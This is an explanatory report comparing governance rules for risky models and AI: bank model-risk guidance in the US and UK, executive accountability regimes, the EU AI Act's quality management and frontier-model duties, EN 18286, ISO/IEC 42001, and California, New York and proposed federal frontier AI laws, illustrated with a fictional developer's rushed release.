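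Banks are also no longer expected to review every model yearly, and the timing of validation now depends on the model. Banks should generally validate a model before first using it, but they can use it sooner for an urgent business need if they pay closer attention to its limitations and choose suitable controls. The two-sentence passage on documentation describes it as helpful for continuity and for tracking recommendations and exceptions, and drops the expectation that an outsider could understand the model from its file.

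The Federal Reserve states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". The agencies had already adopted rules in 2021 that stopped examiners from criticising a bank merely for departing from guidance, and SR 26-2 cites those rules in a footnote. Under the same footnote, the agencies can still act if poor model risk management leads to a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound" practice. A supervisor therefore needs more than a missing validation report to criticise a bank. In August 2026 the OCC and FDIC issued a joint rule on unsafe or unsound practices and on formal criticisms of banks, which the OCC (2026) presented as part of an effort to focus on the most significant risks.

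Another footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which can take actions, because the agencies consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". Other kinds of AI remain covered, and banks should use their general risk management to decide what controls the excluded systems need. The part of the banking regime that seems most relevant to frontier AI therefore does not apply to it.

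In the bulletin that announced the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also promised a request for information on how banks use AI. By June, examiners were asking banks about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026).

On 4 November the OCC (2026) issued a framework for its examiners, mainly on generative and agentic AI. It uses the term "super intelligence" for AI in general, following a recent executive order. The framework suggests stronger controls where a failure would do more damage, however advanced the technology is. For example, a simple program that can start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists familiar suggestions such as inventories,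 accountable executives and approvals at key stages. The framework creates no enforceable requirements for banks.

### The British approach

The British equivalent is the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), or SS1/23, which took effect on 17 May 2024. It applies to banks, building societies and some investment firms, provided they have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold.

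SS1/23 asks for more than SR 26-2. A bank must sort its models into tiers by importance and complexity, and the tier affects how rigorously it validates them. The board sets limits on how much model risk it will accept, and its members should personally challenge the results of the most important models. Each year the bank compares its practice with the principles, reports any shortcomings to the board and updates its plans for fixing them. The regulator can ask to see the results.

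The British definition of a model also includes methods with qualitative output. A language model that writes credit assessments could therefore count as a model if the bank relies on its output. The Prudential Regulation Authority applies the principles regardless of technology.

| | SR 11-7 (2011 to 2026) | SR 26-2 (since April 2026) | SS1/23 (since May 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | All those supervised by the agencies, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets | Those with approved internal capital models |
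| Outputs covered | Numerical | Numerical, from complex methods | Numerical or qualitative |
| Regular review | Every model at least yearly | Varies by model | Varies by risk tier, plus a yearly self-assessment |
| Generative AI | Not mentioned | Excluded | Included if it meets the definition |
| Named executive for the whole system | No | No | Yes |

SS1/23 remains in force. In April 2026 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) extended its use by telling banks with approved internal models to assess their stress-test models against it too. The PRA's *Low Impact Amendments Finalisation April 2026* (2026) also confirms that a bank does not have to meet SS1/23's principles to get a capital model approved. The bank has 12 months after its first approval to meet them.

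### The Senior Managers Regime

The named executive in SS1/23 comes from the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, a wider British law on personal responsibility. After the financial crisis, the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards complained in *Changing Banking for Good* (2013) that senior bankers had avoided blame by pleading ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Parliament responded by creating the regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016 and later spread to most financial companies.

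A regulator must approve each senior manager before they take the job. The company submits a *statement of responsibilities* setting out what that person answers for, and banks also keep a map showing how the responsibilities fit together. For staff below that level who could do serious harm, the company itself certifies each year that they are fit for their jobs.

Senior managers also have a *duty of responsibility*. To penalise a manager under this duty, a regulator must show that the company broke a requirement, that the manager was responsible for the activity concerned, and that the manager did not take the steps someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach. A manager who took those steps is not liable, however serious the breach. The original law would have made managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but in May 2016, two months after the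 regime began, Parliament moved the burden of proof to the regulator.

The Prudential Regulation Authority expects the executive responsible for models to be the most senior person in charge of the risks the models create. That person's statement of responsibilities must mention model risk management, and the job may include ensuring effective challenge, providing enough resources and acting promptly on problems. The owners, developers and users of each model keep their own responsibilities. At Larkfield, the head of product and the chief executive could each deny having approved the release. A statement of responsibilities would have established in advance who was accountable for it.

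The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) found that about 95 per cent of the companies it surveyed thought the regime was improving individual behaviour. This is weak evidence, because the companies were answering their own regulator and the survey had no comparison group. The improvement may well be real, but the survey can't show whether it prevented any failures.

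Public penalties for senior managers have been rare, and some of the best-known concern personal conduct. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. A case about a failed computer system is more relevant to AI developers. When TSB, a British bank, moved its customers' accounts to a new platform in 2018, many customers lost access to them. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that the bank supervised its main supplier properly. He had relied on the supplier's assurances that it was ready without making sure that TSB examined them sufficiently. TSB itself paid £48.65 million in penalties.

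The small number of cases could mean that the regime deters carelessness, or that regulators find carelessness hard to prove. Companies have complained about the cost of approvals and paperwork. In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators consulted on reforms intended to halve the regime's burden. Among other changes, fewer roles would need advance approval, and more flexible rules would replace the certification rules in statute. Named senior managers would still answer for particular areas.

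### Executive certification

American law more often makes executives sign a statement about their company. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Under section 302, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must certify in every quarterly and annual report that they have reviewed it, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false statement, and that they have evaluated the company's controls over disclosure. They must also tell the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses in the company's financial controls and any fraud by people involved in those controls.

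Section 906 adds prison terms of up to 10 years for executives who knowingly certify a false report, and up to 20 years if they do so wilfully. Proving knowledge is difficult. In 2003 prosecutors charged Richard Scrushy, the former head of the hospital company HealthSouth, in the first such case against a chief executive. Several of his finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in an accounting fraud, but a jury acquitted Scrushy in 2005.

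Many executives protect themselves by asking the managers below them to sign similar statements. This can expose problems, because a manager who has to sign has a reason to report them. It can also produce signatures from people who all relied on somebody else. JPMorgan's first-quarter report for 2012 included the required certificates, but the bank later restated its profit for the quarter, lowering it by $459 million, because its traders had overvalued their positions.

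Since 2018, New York's financial regulator has required banks, insurers and other companies it licenses to certify each year that they comply with its cybersecurity rules. In 2021 it fined the brokerage National Securities Corporation $3 million after finding, among other failings, that the company had certified compliance without fully introducing multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in.

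The regulator strengthened the rule in November 2023. The highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer must now both sign the statement, and the company must keep the evidence behind it for five years. If the company did not materially comply during the year, it must instead file an admission that identifies the requirements it missed and gives a timetable for meeting them.

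## What quality management system does the EU AI Act require?

Article 17 of the EU's AI Act requires every provider of a high-risk AI system to run a documented quality management system, and lists thirteen things it must contain. Much of the list resembles European medical device law. Whether an AI system is high-risk depends on its use, such as choosing between job applicants, not on how capable the underlying model is. A company could therefore train one of the world's most capable models and have no duties under Article 17.

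### Who needs one, and from when

Annex III of the Act lists eight areas in which AI can be high-risk, including hiring, education, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and access to essential services such as credit. AI can also be high-risk if EU law requires an outside assessment of a regulated product, such as a medical device, and the AI is that product or performs a safety function in it. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has someone else develop it, and markets it or puts it into use under its own name.

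Suppose Larkfield, the fictional frontier developer, sells a tool that uses its own model to rank job applicants. Larkfield is then the provider of a high-risk system and needs a quality management system for the tool. If Larkfield only sells access to the model, and a recruitment agency builds the tool and sells it under its own name, the agency is the provider. An employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank applicants can also become a provider. The Act's chapter on general-purpose models, which the Code of Practice helps developers follow, does not require a quality management system.

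If Larkfield sells the tool, it will probably answer to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, gives the AI Office sole supervision of systems when the same company or group developed both the system and the model it is built on, except in some sectors that have their own supervisor. The office can request information, inspect premises and impose fines.

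Article 17 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for AI in regulated products. The amending law postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The Commission had proposed starting the high-risk rules once standards were available, but lawmakers preferred fixed dates.

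The amendments also let all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified quality management system, which the original Act allowed only for the very smallest companies. Banks that provide AI systems such as credit-scoring software can meet most of Article 17 by following EU rules on their internal governance, but they still need the Act's procedures for risk management, monitoring and incident reporting.

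### The thirteen elements

The letters in this table are those of Article 17(1). The last column compares each group with the device rules.

| Group | What the provider must have | Counterpart in device rules |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | (a) A strategy for complying with the Act, including procedures for managing changes to the system | Change control; European device law also requires a strategy |
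| Design and testing | (b) Procedures for designing the system and verifying the design; (c) procedures for developing it and controlling its quality; (d) tests before, during and after development, and how often to run them; (e) the technical standards it will apply, and how it will comply where they fall short | Design controls, including verification and validation |
| Data | (f) Procedures for handling data, from collection and labelling to storage and retention | No direct counterpart |
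| Risk | (g) The risk management system that Article 9 requires | Risk management |
| Monitoring and incidents | (h) Monitoring after the system is on the market; (i) procedures for reporting serious incidents; (j) arrangements for communicating with authorities, customers and others | Complaint handling; reports of injuries and malfunctions |
| Records | (k) A system for keeping all relevant documents and information | Design and production files |
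| Resources and accountability | (l) Management of resources, including security of supply; (m) a framework setting out what managers and other staff are responsible for under every other element | Management responsibility, training and purchasing controls |

Data needs its own element because training examples largely determine how an AI system behaves. If Larkfield trained its hiring tool on a client's past decisions, the tool could learn to repeat the client's prejudices. Under element (f), Larkfield would need set procedures for collecting, labelling and filtering those decisions.

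A provider must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a death within ten days and most other serious incidents within fifteen days, according to *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, an analysis by the law firm CMS. The provider can send an incomplete report first and a full one later. Larkfield could not meet these deadlines if its support staff filed early warnings under spam, as they did in the fictional release.

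Like the AI Act, the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 lists thirteen elements of a quality management system, and its requirement for a compliance strategy has almost the same wording. The device list includes corrective and preventive action (CAPA), but the AI Act's list in Article 17(1) does not. The AI Act does require a provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules, but Article 17 does not explicitly require a procedure for finding the cause of the fault.

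### The product-safety system behind the list

The lists are similar because both laws use the EU's product-safety system, known as the New Legislative Framework. The legislation sets *essential requirements*, which are results a product must achieve, and standards bodies then write detailed technical standards at the Commission's request. Before selling a product, the manufacturer carries out a *conformity assessment* to show that the product meets the requirements. National authorities can check products on the market and order a manufacturer to fix or withdraw them.

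A quality management system helps a company show that it can keep meeting the requirements as it changes its product. For most Annex III systems, the provider assesses its own quality management system. CMS explains that an independent assessor, called a *notified body*, examines the quality management system for certain biometric systems, while the general route is *internal control*, in which the provider verifies that it complies with Article 17. Larkfield could therefore start selling its hiring tool before any outsider had looked at its procedures. The AI Office could ask for the records later, but perhaps only after a complaint.

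### What EN 18286 asks for

Article 17 is short, so CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards bodies, wrote a standard, EN 18286, to give providers more detail about what to do. It was published in July 2026, according to *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026), an announcement from BSI, Britain's standards body. The details below come from a public draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), and the final text may differ. The draft's scope statement covered organisations that provide AI systems in general, but the final version is primarily for providers of high-risk systems, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *EN 18286* (2026).

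The draft's requirements, in clauses 4 to 10, cover the quality system and compliance strategy, management responsibility, planning, support (staff, skills and communication), product realisation, operation and control, and performance evaluation. Providers that already have a quality system for another purpose do not need a separate one. For example, a medical device maker that follows ISO 13485 can add the new requirements to its existing procedures.

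The draft defines quality as fulfilling regulatory requirements, which a note explains as complying with the AI Act. ISO 9001's definition also covers customers' expectations. A hiring tool that recruiters find slow and awkward could therefore fully meet the draft's definition of quality. This narrower definition stops a company from weighing applicants' rights against its customers' convenience. But it also ties quality to the rules for one use, so the hacking ability of Larkfield's model would hardly affect the quality of its hiring tool under the draft.

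#### Management responsibility

Top management must set a quality policy and make sure the system has enough resources and works as intended. It must also give someone the authority to keep the system in line with the standard and report on how it performs. The provider must make a specific role responsible for overseeing risk management and approving risk control measures. It may outsource tasks, but it remains responsible for them.

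"Top management" may be less senior than it sounds. If a quality management system covers only part of an organisation, the draft defines top management as the people who run that part. Larkfield could limit its system to the division that makes the hiring tool, and its head would count as top management. The chief executive and the board might never see a quality report. British banks, by contrast, must give responsibility for model risk to a senior manager whose appointment the regulator has approved.

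#### Product realisation

*Product realisation*, a term that ISO 13485 also uses, covers the work of turning an idea into a finished product. The provider starts by stating the system's intended purpose, then translates the law into requirements for the system. These requirements must be complete, unambiguous, testable and consistent with each other, and someone must review and approve them before the system goes on the market.

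For the hiring tool, a requirement might be that when two CVs differ only in the applicant's name, their scores differ by no more than one point in a hundred. Larkfield would set this limit in its test plan and verify the tool by running thousands of paired CVs through it. To validate the tool, it would also have to check that the requirements suited real recruitment, perhaps by watching recruiters use the rankings. If recruiters ignore everyone below tenth place, someone could miss an interview because of a one-point difference. The provider must complete validation before release, even for minor modifications.

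The draft requires reviews during design but, unlike the American device rule of 1996, doesn't require an independent person to take part. It also has nothing as explicit as the "effective challenge" that American regulators expect in banks. A team could comply fully with the clause on design reviews while reviewing only its own work.

#### Changes and faults

The provider needs a process for controlling planned changes and reviewing the effects of unintended ones. In particular, the provider must check whether a change is a *substantial modification*, a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment.

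These rules can indirectly affect a frontier developer's work on its models. The draft requires checks on supplied components, even when the supplier is inside the provider's own company. It also recommends linking each version of a system to the version of the model it uses. If the hiring tool used the model that Larkfield's engineer retrained just before its release, the team responsible for the tool would have to review the change, because the retraining might also have altered how the model scores applicants. But the team would check the model only for its use in hiring, so it would have no reason to repeat the cyberattack tests.

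Providers can also plan changes in advance, which is useful for systems that keep learning after release. The draft suggests documenting the expected changes, the steps and test limits for making them, and their likely impact. The FDA asks for much the same in a predetermined change control plan, but it must authorise the plan first, whereas an EU provider under internal control approves its own plan.

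A *nonconformity* is a failure to meet a requirement. The provider must tell those concerned, who can include authorities, distributors and the organisations using the system, about nonconformities and what it is doing about them. The draft defines corrective action much as the FDA does, which partly makes up for the absence of CAPA from Article 17. If the hiring tool started giving lower scores to applicants with career breaks, Larkfield would have to correct the affected scores and find out what caused the problem.

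### Does following the standard prove compliance?

Published accounts of EN 18286's legal status conflict, partly because people use the word "harmonised" in two ways. The draft defines a harmonised standard as one that European standards bodies adopt at the Commission's request. EN 18286 met this definition on publication, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* calls it harmonised. But a standard has no special legal effect until the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. The iTeh catalogue entry gives EN 18286's status in June 2026 as "Not Harmonized".

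The Commission has since cited EN 18286. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, records that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the Official Journal published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, a report on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es, dates the Commission's announcement to 19 October.

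Citation gives providers who follow the standard a *presumption of conformity*: authorities assume that these providers meet the legal requirements the standard covers, unless evidence shows otherwise. Using the standard remains voluntary, and a provider can show compliance in another way.

It is less clear which articles the presumption covers. The European Commission's 2025 request to the standards bodies refers to Articles 9 to 15, which cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy and security. That range excludes Article 17, the main subject of EN 18286. The presumption was designed for the properties of AI systems, whereas Article 17 concerns how a company manages quality.

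On the other hand, CMS reports that Annex ZA of the draft, which links the standard to the law, matches its clauses to every element of Article 17(1). The amending law also mentions standards that give a presumption of conformity with the Act's "requirements or obligations", a phrase broad enough to include Article 17. However, that phrase is in a recital, which explains the law but doesn't create rights of its own.

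An authority would probably accept a properly run EN 18286 system as good evidence of compliance with Article 17. But a provider that relied on an automatic presumption of compliance would be taking a legal risk until a court or the Commission settled the question. The standard also does little to show compliance with Articles 9 to 15, because it leaves most of the detail to companion standards, such as the draft prEN 18228 for risk management. Larkfield would still have to prove that its hiring tool was accurate, even if it followed EN 18286 perfectly.

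### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certificates

Companies that want an outside body to certify their AI governance usually use a different standard, ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an *AI management system*, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and controls that an organisation uses to govern its work with AI.

Certification is voluntary. Auditors from an independent certification body first read the company's documents to see whether it is ready. They then interview staff and sample records to check whether staff follow the procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. It covers only the products or departments the company puts forward. The company lists which of the standard's 38 suggested controls it uses and explains why it left out the rest.

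Amazon Web Services announced in November 2024 that it had obtained a certificate, and Anthropic announced one in January 2025. The Amazon certificate covered only four named services, including Amazon Bedrock, through which customers can use models from several developers. The scope of a certificate therefore matters as much as the company's name, because a certificate for a service that hosts models does not necessarily cover how their developers trained them.

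An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not establish compliance with Article 17. According to CMS, the international standard covers an organisation's general ability to manage AI, whereas EN 18286 covers whether each AI system complies with the law. EN 18286 adds topics from Article 17 such as serious incident reporting, monitoring after sale and technical documentation. The two standards overlap enough for companies to reuse much of their work, and an annex to the draft matches the clauses of one to the other.

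The certificate does not show that a model is safe either. An auditor could confirm that Larkfield had a procedure for testing a model's cyberattack skill and that its staff had followed it, but would not normally repeat the forty test attacks or judge whether ten successes was a sensible limit. Larkfield could raise the limit to thirty, record its reasons and keep its certificate. Certification still has two advantages over Article 17 for a frontier developer: an outsider checks the records, and the certificate can cover general-purpose models.

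### Late standards and private rule-makers

The most common complaint about the Act's standards is that they are late. The Commission asked for them in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but no draft reached public consultation until October 2025, when EN 18286 did. The European Parliament and Council acknowledge in the amending law that late standards and delays in setting up national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected. Under the original timetable, providers of hiring tools would have had to comply more than two months before the Official Journal cited EN 18286.

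This is a good reason for some delay, but a weaker one for Article 17 than for requirements such as accuracy, which providers need agreed ways to measure. The thirteen elements have been public since 2024, and companies could have started from ISO 9001 or ISO 13485. The postponement means that the people these systems assess will wait another 16 months for the protection.

CEN and CENELEC tried to make up time with measures from October 2025 that let them publish a draft straight after a positive vote in the consultation, with no separate formal vote, according to Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry*. This saves months but removes a chance to catch mistakes.

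There is also concern about who writes the standards. In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions, asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards bodies develop them (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Standards bodies are private organisations, but once the Commission cites a standard, its text affects who has to prove what in a dispute. Anyone could comment on the draft of EN 18286 through a national standards body for about two months, but a consultation doesn't necessarily reveal who wrote a clause or why the drafters rejected a comment.

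The draft's content is also open to criticism. It sets no limits for accuracy or bias and leaves each provider to choose them. A standard for every industry probably could not do otherwise, and the FDA's 1996 rule took the same approach for the same reason. The draft's treatment of consultation is harder to defend. An example in the text calls it "essential" to consult workers when developing a system to recruit or manage them, but the clause itself says only that providers "should consider" consulting the people affected. Only the "shall" clauses are mandatory, so Larkfield could conform to the draft without consulting any job applicants about its hiring tool.

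## What do frontier AI laws require of a developer's internal governance?

The rules for a developer that only trains a general-purpose model centre on the frontier AI framework, a written risk policy that the developer shows to the public or a regulator and must then follow. Such a developer does not have to run the quality management system described in Article 17. Framework rules applied in the EU and California in early December 2026, and New York's were due to follow on 1 January 2027. Congress had several bills before it but had passed none.

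### Which developers the rules cover

Lawmakers identify frontier models mainly by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would reach the EU threshold in under twelve days and the state threshold in nearly four months. A developer can contest the EU's presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk.

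The two states require a framework only from "large" frontier developers, those with revenue of roughly $500 million or more in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers must publish a short report with each new model and report grave incidents, and they must not make false statements about catastrophic risk. The New York law doesn't cover companies that only use or build on someone else's model, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

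Revenue is an imperfect guide to danger, because a laboratory can raise billions of dollars and train a very capable model before it sells much. The main federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), therefore also counts spending. It defines a large frontier developer as one that took in more than $50 million over the previous three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A company with $200 million in sales and $3 billion in spending over that period would need a framework under the bill but not under either state law. A company with no sales would be exempt from all three, even if it used a dangerous model every day in its own research.

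### The EU's Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act gives providers of models with systemic risk four duties. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents without undue delay; and protect the model and its hardware with adequate cybersecurity. The article doesn't mention committees, procedures or responsible executives. Those come from the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025.

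Signing the Code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed all of it in summer 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta announced that it would not sign. A company that does not sign still has the duties in Article 55 and must show the AI Office another adequate way of meeting them. The Commission must take a company's commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine, but signing does not give the presumption of conformity that a cited harmonised standard can.

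Each signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework, puts it into practice and gives the AI Office a copy. The framework sets out when the company will evaluate its models, how much risk it will accept, who is responsible for what, and how it will keep the document up to date. It must deal with at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and large-scale manipulation of people.

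Two measures in the Code connect this document to the company's decisions. Measure 4.1 requires the company to divide each risk into measurable tiers, usually based on what a model can do, and to justify the point at which it considers the risk unacceptable. It must leave a safety margin because tests can miss things and safeguards can fail. Under Measure 4.2, the company may continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise, it must first take steps such as adding safeguards or restricting the model, and then reassess the risks.

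A safety margin might have changed Larkfield's decision. Its update completed eleven test attacks on one run and eight on the next, an average just under the limit of ten. If Larkfield had known that scores vary by about three and had set its limit at seven to allow for this, both runs would have exceeded the limit, and Measure 4.2 would have required the six weeks of extra work before release.

The company both sets the limit and decides whether it has met it, which is an obvious weakness. Larkfield could have decided that a margin of half an attack was enough, but it would have had to defend that choice in its Model Report to the AI Office. The Code also asks signatories to let qualified independent evaluators test the model in most cases. These evaluators can show that a score is wrong, but they do not normally judge whether the company would have acted on the correct score.

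Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce Article 55 through the AI Office. The office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and appoint independent experts to help. The Commission can order a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Because the Code is not law, the Commission would still have to prove that a signatory had breached the Act, but if the signatory had ignored its own framework, that would be strong evidence of a breach.

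### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity and the use of outside evaluators. One of the ten is "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes."

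The statute does not define those practices, and it does not require a safety committee, a quality management system, an internal auditor or a named executive. It is slightly more specific about release decisions. The framework must explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The developer therefore needs some way to get this evidence to the people who decide, but it can choose how.

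The words "comply with" make a company's own policy legally binding. If Larkfield's published framework said that no model goes on sale without the safety committee's approval, a release that the committee only "noted" could break the law. If the framework said only that the committee "considers" each release, the same conduct would probably be lawful. Precise promises are easier to enforce, so the law gives cautious lawyers a reason to write vague ones. Publication discourages vagueness, because researchers, customers and journalists can see which companies promise little.

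A developer can also change the commitments in its framework. It must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If Larkfield raised its limit this way, outsiders could criticise the decision, but the law would not require anyone outside the company to approve it.

California's attorney general enforces the framework duty and can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. No agency carries out routine inspections like the FDA's, so the attorney general would often have to learn from an employee that a developer had departed from its published framework. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for doing so. An overruled reviewer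 like Larkfield's could use that channel if he had reasonable cause to believe that the release created a specific and substantial danger.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires large developers to publish and comply with a framework that, as under SB 53, covers their internal governance practices. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. According to DWT, she objected that the bill placed broad obligations on large models without "adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced much of the act with text modelled on SB 53.

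The earlier version went further. It required a developer's safety protocol to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance, which would have told the regulator who they were. It also banned the release of a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under that ban, a court could have found a release unlawful even if the developer had fully followed its own protocol. Early drafts of the bill also required a yearly outside audit, but DWT's account doesn't list one among the duties in the amended act. The amendments cut the maximum penalties from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

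In return, New York gained a specialised regulator. The act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, which already requires banks and insurers to certify their cybersecurity each year. The department can make any rules it needs to implement the act, a broad power that DWT contrasts with the position in California. It could perhaps use this power to specify what counts as an adequate governance practice, but it is less clear that it could bring back a duty lawmakers had just removed, such as naming a senior executive.

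The office will also receive information to help it supervise large developers. They must file a statement identifying their main owners and contacts, and must pay a share of the office's costs. Every three months, they must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, unless they and the office agree in writing on another timetable. DWT advises companies to consider asking for less frequent reporting.

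An executive order by President Trump directs federal agencies to contest state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". DWT think the Californian and New York laws could be prime targets.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

California gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York allows 72 hours. If Larkfield's staff recognised an incident at six on a Friday evening, the New York report would be due by six on Monday evening. Both states shorten the limit to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

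The New York period begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. A company therefore needs staff who can recognise an incident and know whom to tell, including at weekends. Lawyers could dispute whether Larkfield "learned" the facts when support staff filed the first warnings under spam or only when a security analyst connected them.

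According to DWT, New York's deadline for reporting critical incidents covers the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or a loss of control only if it results in death or bodily injury. If criminals copied Larkfield's best model but had not yet hurt anyone, the company would not have to report the theft as a critical incident. The federal FRONTIER bill would require developers to report theft or loss of control even if no one had been hurt. This seems the better rule for frontier AI, because early reports are meant to let others act before the injury happens.

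Under the EU Code, a signatory's deadline for a first report depends on the event and runs from when the signatory becomes aware of a model's involvement. The deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for other serious harm. The theft of a model's weights can have a five-day deadline even if nobody is hurt.

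### Audits and verification in the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. LegiScan's legislative database entry, *US HB9925* (2026), lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill would impose much the same framework duty on large frontier developers as California's and New York's laws. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would also set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year, so a developer could not comply with a short, vague framework.

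#### The yearly compliance audit

Every large developer would have to hire an outside auditor once a year to check whether it had followed its framework. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The auditor would have access to the staff, records and systems it needed, but the developer could require that the work be done on its premises or that no documents be removed.

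The auditor's report would say whether the developer had substantially complied, and describe and explain any material departures. It would also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for the framework had real power to carry it out. Schemes that check only job titles would not detect this. At Larkfield, an auditor could ask the safety reviewer what happened when he objected, and would learn about the unrecorded phone call. The developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

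Like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a compliance audit still takes the company's own limits as given, however lax they are.

#### Licensed verifiers for the largest companies

To deal with this problem, the bill adds another check for "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to hire an *independent verification organisation*, a private body licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether the framework, the company's governance and its safeguards were adequate. The assessment would be continuous, with a report at least every six months, and would cover models the company used only internally.

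The verifier sends each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, which prevents the developer from negotiating the findings first. The developer has 14 days to say what it will do about any recommended corrections. The verifier then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those plans are enough. The developer must send that opinion and the main findings to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the original report. If new information overturns an earlier finding, the verifier must issue another report within a week of reaching that conclusion.

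This comes close to the effective challenge that American regulators expect in banks. The verifier would have expertise and access, and a developer could not hide the verifier's criticism from the government. The verifier's influence is less certain, because the section on verification penalises a developer that fails to respond to a recommendation but does not expressly penalise one that responds by refusing. The Under Secretary could write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

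The verifier has mixed incentives. The developer chooses it, so a strict verifier may lose customers to a lenient one. But the Under Secretary could revoke its licence if a company it had approved turned out to be managing catastrophic risk badly. The verifier could keep the licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out, which gives it a good reason to put criticism in writing. The bill protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except where wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. That protection may be necessary to persuade anyone to do the work, but it removes the threat of negligence claims, a threat that helps keep other professions careful.

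Penalties under the bill could reach $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. A year-long violation could therefore cost a developer $365 million, far more than the penalty for a single violation under either state law.

### The later federal proposals

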